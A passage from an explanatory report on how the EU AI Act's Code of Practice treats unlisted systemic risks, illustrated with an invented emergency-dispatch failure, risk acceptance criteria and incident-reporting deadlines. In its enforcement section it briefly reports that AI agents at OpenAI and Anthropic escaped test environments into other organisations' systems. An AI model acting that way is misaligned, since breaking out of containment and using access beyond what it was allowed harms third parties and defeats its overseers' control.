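So far, the largest signatories have published little evidence of this kind of search. In May 2026 OpenAI issued a public summary of its framework under the Code, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It describes a "holistic risk assessment process" that draws on internal research, outside experts, industry bodies and governments, including the European Commission. The process produced four categories, the same as the Code's four specified risks.

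OpenAI's definition of systemic risk could cover some accidents. It covers foreseeable and material risks of severe harm, including a model's material contribution to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. An explosion at a chemical plant could meet that threshold. Harm to mental health fits less well because it would consist of many separate incidents, although the word "including" means the definition could still cover it. The document also serves as OpenAI's framework under California's law on frontier AI, which may explain why its definition differs from the EU's.

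A company can adopt the Code's definitions without testing for everything they cover. OpenAI repeats the Code's phrase about CBRN "attacks or accidents", but its three levels of CBRN capability all concern help with creating threats or weapons, so the risk of an accident at an industrial plant could fall within the category without OpenAI measuring it. OpenAI also says it is at an early stage in assessing harmful manipulation, so even its work on the risks the Code names is incomplete.

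OpenAI's older *Preparedness Framework* for severe risks suggests why a company might leave such risks out. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, to be included, a capability had to create a danger that was all of the following: plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible. These criteria are stricter than the Code, which does not require a risk to be measurable before a provider identifies it and treats speed and irreversibility only as contributing characteristics. The criteria may have changed since, because OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

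OpenAI treats mental health as a matter of product safety. In October 2025, it said it would add emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard tests for future models. It therefore already collects much of the evidence it would need to assess the chatbot case under the Code, including estimates of how many people are affected. OpenAI does not explain in its governance framework why it does not count this risk as systemic.

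Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* says the company's Frontier Compliance Framework covers the same four areas and adds AI sabotage to loss of control. Anthropic says it works to identify a wide range of potential risks, but the thresholds in its separate Responsible Scaling Policy concern chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research.

Google DeepMind's framework, as summarised in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), covered CBRN, cyber and manipulation risks, machine-learning research, and, on an exploratory basis, misalignment. It had no separate category for accidents caused by simple unreliability.

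These are only three of the signatories, and the evidence about them does not show what Microsoft, Mistral AI or xAI do. Public documents may also be less complete than those the AI Office receives. Signatories must give it their full frameworks, and their Model Reports must describe how they searched for risks under the five types. A company may therefore have considered risks involving chemical plants or dispatch centres and rejected them for good reasons that the public cannot see.

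### Tools built on the Code

The *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which the non-profit AI evaluator METR wrote for companies to adapt, follows the Code's process more visibly than OpenAI's summary does. The imaginary company in it reviews risks under all five types, always selects the four specified risks, and selects others by criteria that include their potential for large-scale impact, their speed and how hard they are to remedy. It also publishes which risks it considered and why it included or excluded each one. Publishing this would let outsiders check whether a company had considered the three cases.

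METR's wording on capabilities is looser than the law's. The test in its template is whether risks "stem from our models' advanced capabilities", which is close to the causal test described above. However, the template's examples of risks leave out major accidents and public mental health, and its sample risk levels cover only the four specified risks. METR tells developers to add levels for any other risk they select, but a company that merely filled in the template could easily overlook this instruction.

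Public benchmarks offer even less help with unlisted risks. The Systemic Risk Index, presented in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, grades 18 models with 1,188 test items from 19 benchmarks, all sorted into the four specified risks. Users of the index can also choose how much a model's capability should affect its grade. The formula is

score = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

where *s* is the model's safety score, *c* is its capability score and *w* is the weight that the user gives to capability. Take two models that both score 80 for safety, with a weight of 0.5. If one has a capability score of 20, its grade is 80. If the other has a capability score of 60, its grade falls to about 57.

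This makes sense for biological weapons, where a more capable model could give a terrorist better help. It is misleading for wrong doses or misjudged emergency calls, because a more capable model usually makes fewer such mistakes. These risks grow if people rely on the model more than its reliability justifies, and the formula has no term for reliance. A test for unlisted risks would need to measure both how often a model fails and how many hospitals, plants or dispatch centres would fail when it does.

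## How such a risk is judged acceptable and how harm is reported

A provider that identifies the shared failure of dispatch centres as a systemic risk must handle it much as it would the risk of biological weapons, but has more choice in the tests it uses to decide whether the risk is acceptable.

### Analysing the risk

Measures 3.1 to 3.5 of the Code describe the risk analysis. The provider gathers information that does not depend on the particular model, evaluates the model, works out how the harm could occur, estimates its probability and severity, and monitors the model after release.

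For the dispatch centres, the provider could review past failures of ordinary dispatch software, then test the model on realistic calls before each update. The Code of Practice requires evaluations to include open-ended testing, which looks for behaviour that nobody predicted. The results must also reliably indicate how the model behaves outside the test. Tests on neatly typed transcripts would be a poor guide if real callers shout, cry or switch languages.

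To model the risk, the provider breaks each scenario into a sequence of steps. For example, a faulty update passes the tests, reaches all six countries, and misjudges strokes for several hours before anyone notices. Someone could stop the harm at each step. Monitoring after release depends heavily on the dispatch centres, because the provider cannot see when an ambulance arrives late.

Under Appendix 3.5, independent external evaluators must also assess the model, for unlisted risks as well as the four specified ones. A provider can skip this if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that already qualifies as a safe reference. It can also proceed without external evaluators if it searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none who were qualified. In that case, it must treat their absence as additional uncertainty when deciding whether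 the risk is acceptable.

This second exception could matter a lot for unlisted risks. Evaluators need significant expertise in the risk and experience in testing models, and probably few people have both for emergency dispatch. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission accepts that the field of outside evaluators is still developing and plans to take this into account in enforcement. The AI Office has also held a workshop on evaluators' qualifications and independence, which is the subject of the Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

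### Deciding what is acceptable

Measure 4.1 requires the provider to define risk tiers for each of the four specified risks. These tiers are measurable levels based on what a model can do, and at least one must be a level the model has not yet reached. For example, a tier for biological weapons might be that a model gives a novice substantial help towards making such a weapon.

Tiers suit dangers that grow with a model's capability, but the danger of misjudged emergency calls usually does not. Measure 4.1(1)(b) therefore lets a provider use "other appropriate systemic risk acceptance criteria" where tiers are unsuitable, but only if the risk is not a specified one.

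The exception relaxes two other requirements. Tiers must be measurable, but other criteria need not be. A provider must also estimate when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far, but only for risks that have tiers.

The provider must justify its chosen criteria in its Framework, the standing document on how it assesses and limits systemic risks. It must apply them with a safety margin that allows for flawed tests, later changes to the model and safeguards that stop working. It must also judge whether the systemic risks are acceptable when taken together, so several risks that are each barely acceptable could still be unacceptable in combination.

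Measure 4.2 also applies to unlisted risks. If a risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, the provider must take measures before proceeding. It can withhold the model, restrict its use through the licence, or withdraw or recall it. It must also add safeguards as necessary, then identify and analyse the risks again and decide whether they are acceptable.

### A worked example

All figures in this example are invented. Suppose the provider estimates a 1–2% chance each year that the dispatch centres fail together, causing €200–500 million in damage. Measure 3.4 lists a percentage range combined with a range of damage in euros as one possible format for an estimate.

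The expected loss is the probability multiplied by the cost:

- low estimate: 0.01 × €200 million = €2 million a year
- high estimate: 0.02 × €500 million = €10 million a year

The provider's Framework sets a different test, under which the chance of a loss above €100 million must not exceed 1% a year. Even the cheapest shared failure would cost €200 million, so the full probability of a shared failure counts toward that limit. The upper estimate of 2% fails the test, and the lower estimate of 1% passes with no safety margin.

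The provider therefore bars dispatch centres from using the model until they have backup systems, and it starts sending each update to one centre before the others. The provider now estimates the risk at no more than 0.5%, half the limit, so the risk is acceptable with a margin of two.

Expected loss alone would have been a poor test. An expected loss of €10 million a year could also come from small local failures that cost €10 million every year, and emergency services could plan for those much more easily than for a night when dispatch fails in six countries at once. A provider that earned €30 million a year from dispatch centres might also consider an expected loss of €10 million acceptable, even though patients would bear most of it. The AI Act's definition of risk does not require a provider to multiply probability by severity.

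A limit on large losses also has a weakness, because it treats a €200 million loss the same as a €20 billion one. A careful provider would therefore set stricter limits for worse outcomes.

### When the probabilities are guesses

The larger problem is that the provider has little evidence for its 0.5%. If the yearly chance of a shared failure were 0.5%, the chance of seeing none in *n* years would be 0.995^n, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 598. A provider relying only on its record would therefore need roughly 600 years without a shared failure to be 95% confident that the yearly chance was below 0.5%. Adding more centres would not help much, because the concern is that they all fail together, and six centres observed for one year provide only about one year of evidence about shared failures.

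A provider can instead build the estimate from smaller parts. Suppose it issues ten updates a year, and each has a 0.2% chance of containing a serious fault that the tests miss. The chance of at least one such fault is then about 2% a year. Backups and staged updates would reduce the risk to about 0.5% if they stop three out of four such faults, but only to about 1% if they stop half, which leaves no margin.

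A single centre may not receive enough stroke calls in a few days to reveal that the model is misjudging them, so the true share could well be lower than "three out of four", a figure that is easy to pick because it produces a pass. The safety margin is supposed to cover this kind of doubt, but neither the Code nor the precautionary principle in its recitals specifies how large the margin should be.

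For a risk like this one, a criterion that can be checked directly would be more convincing than a probability. The provider could require every centre to show in an unannounced drill that its staff can go back to ranking calls themselves within ten minutes. It could also require that no update reaches a second country until centres in the first have used it on a set number of stroke calls. Measure 4.1(1)(b) allows such criteria, and an outside evaluator could verify both.

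### What goes into the Model Report

Before placing the model on the market, the provider prepares a Model Report for the AI Office describing the model's systemic risks and how the provider has dealt with them. The report must describe the search for risks and include the risk estimates, the relevant test results with at least five random samples from each evaluation, and the provider's assumptions about how others will use the model. In the dispatch example, one such assumption would be that every centre keeps a working backup.

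Measure 7.3(1)(a) requires a provider to describe how it searched for risks, but does not expressly require it to list the risks it considered and rejected. A provider could describe its interviews and literature reviews without mentioning that it had dismissed the dispatch centres. But under Measure 10.1 it must keep track of key decisions in its risk assessment and show them to the AI Office on request, so the AI Office can still find out about the dismissal.

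The report must also set out the foreseeable conditions under which the provider's reasons for accepting the risk would no longer hold. If the dispatch centres later dismantled their backups, the provider would have to update the report.

### Which incidents count as serious

Under Article 3(49) of the AI Act, an incident involving an AI system, or a malfunction of one, is serious if it leads, even indirectly, to at least one of these outcomes:

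- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The definition refers to AI systems, but the European Commission's guidelines apply the same list to general-purpose models and add serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the theft of a model's parameters.

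A single death is enough to make an incident serious, so a serious incident can be far smaller than a systemic risk. An incident can count as serious even if the provider had not identified the risk beforehand. Reporting can therefore reveal dangers that the provider missed or wrongly dismissed.

Measure 9.3 sets the deadlines for an initial report, counted from the day the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement. The provider must report even if it only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that there is a causal link.

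| Harm | Deadline | In the dispatch example |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Doubtful if staff restore the service by morning |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | If an attacker tampered with the update |
| Death | 10 days | If a patient dies after the model rates a stroke as minor |
| Serious harm to physical or mental health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | If a patient survives with a lasting disability |

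The initial report covers basic facts, such as the dates, the victims and the chain of events, and a full analysis of the causes can come later. The provider then sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The European Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

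### Why a repaired outage may not start the shortest clock

Suppose the faulty update goes out on Monday night, and all six countries return to the previous version by Tuesday morning. Dispatch centres are very probably critical infrastructure, and the disruption was serious because it put lives at risk. But the two-day deadline applies only if the disruption was also irreversible.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains "irreversible" in the most detail. The signs it lists include physical infrastructure that must be rebuilt, contaminated water or soil, essential records that cannot be restored, and a power substation or rail junction that takes years to replace. Going back to last week's software is very different from these. If the update had also permanently destroyed patient records, the two-day deadline would probably apply.

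The draft covers high-risk AI systems and expressly excludes general-purpose models, so a provider of such models can use it only by analogy. According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, the reporting duties it explains will not apply until 2 December 2027 at the earliest. But both sets of rules use the term "serious and irreversible disruption", and it would be odd if it meant something different for models.

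The wording suggests that deaths do not make a disruption irreversible, since the disruption itself must be irreversible and deaths have a separate deadline. One could still argue that they do, because the draft counts contamination, which is also a consequence of a disruption. For high-risk systems, the European Commission recommends an initial report if it is still unclear after two days whether the disruption is irreversible. A model provider would be wise to do the same.

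Suppose that on Friday one centre tells the provider about a patient who died after the model had rated a stroke as minor. The ten-day deadline applies, even though the model contributed to the death only indirectly. The draft gives a very similar example, in which a system wrongly classifies a patient as low risk and a doctor then misses the illness. The start of the ten days is less clear, because the provider learned of the faulty update on Tuesday but of the death only on Friday. A cautious company would count from Tuesday.

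Even though emergency dispatch had failed in six countries, the provider might not have to file an incident report if nobody suffered serious harm. Under the Code, the event would be a near miss, which may require the provider to update its Model Report. Other EU laws require operators of essential services to notify national authorities of significant disruptions, often within 24 hours, so the AI Office may hear of the failure from those authorities first.

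### Enforcement so far

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, require safeguards or a recall, and fine a company up to 3% of its global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The amendment that postponed the main rules for high-risk systems did not affect these powers, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

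*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026) sets out the procedure. The Commission can demand as much access to a model as the provider's own employees have, including to its weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour). A provider facing a fine gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings. In urgent cases involving a risk of serious damage to health or safety, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. It could use this power after a dispatch failure, but only if there were also initial evidence that the provider had broken the Act.

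According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with additional questions about Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. The AI Office has also opened a reporting channel for companies that build products on these models. A maker of dispatch software could use it to report a fault that the model's provider had ignored.

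In October the Commission sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after AI agents at both companies had got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and both happened during testing. That objection would not help the provider in the dispatch example, because its model was already on the market.

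The two cases concern cyber offence and loss of control, both specified risks. None of these reported steps is aimed at an unlisted risk. The closest is about how companies monitor the use of their models, a topic Virkkunen mentioned when describing the requests for information, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). A provider that cannot say how it monitors use cannot know how many dispatch centres depend on its model.
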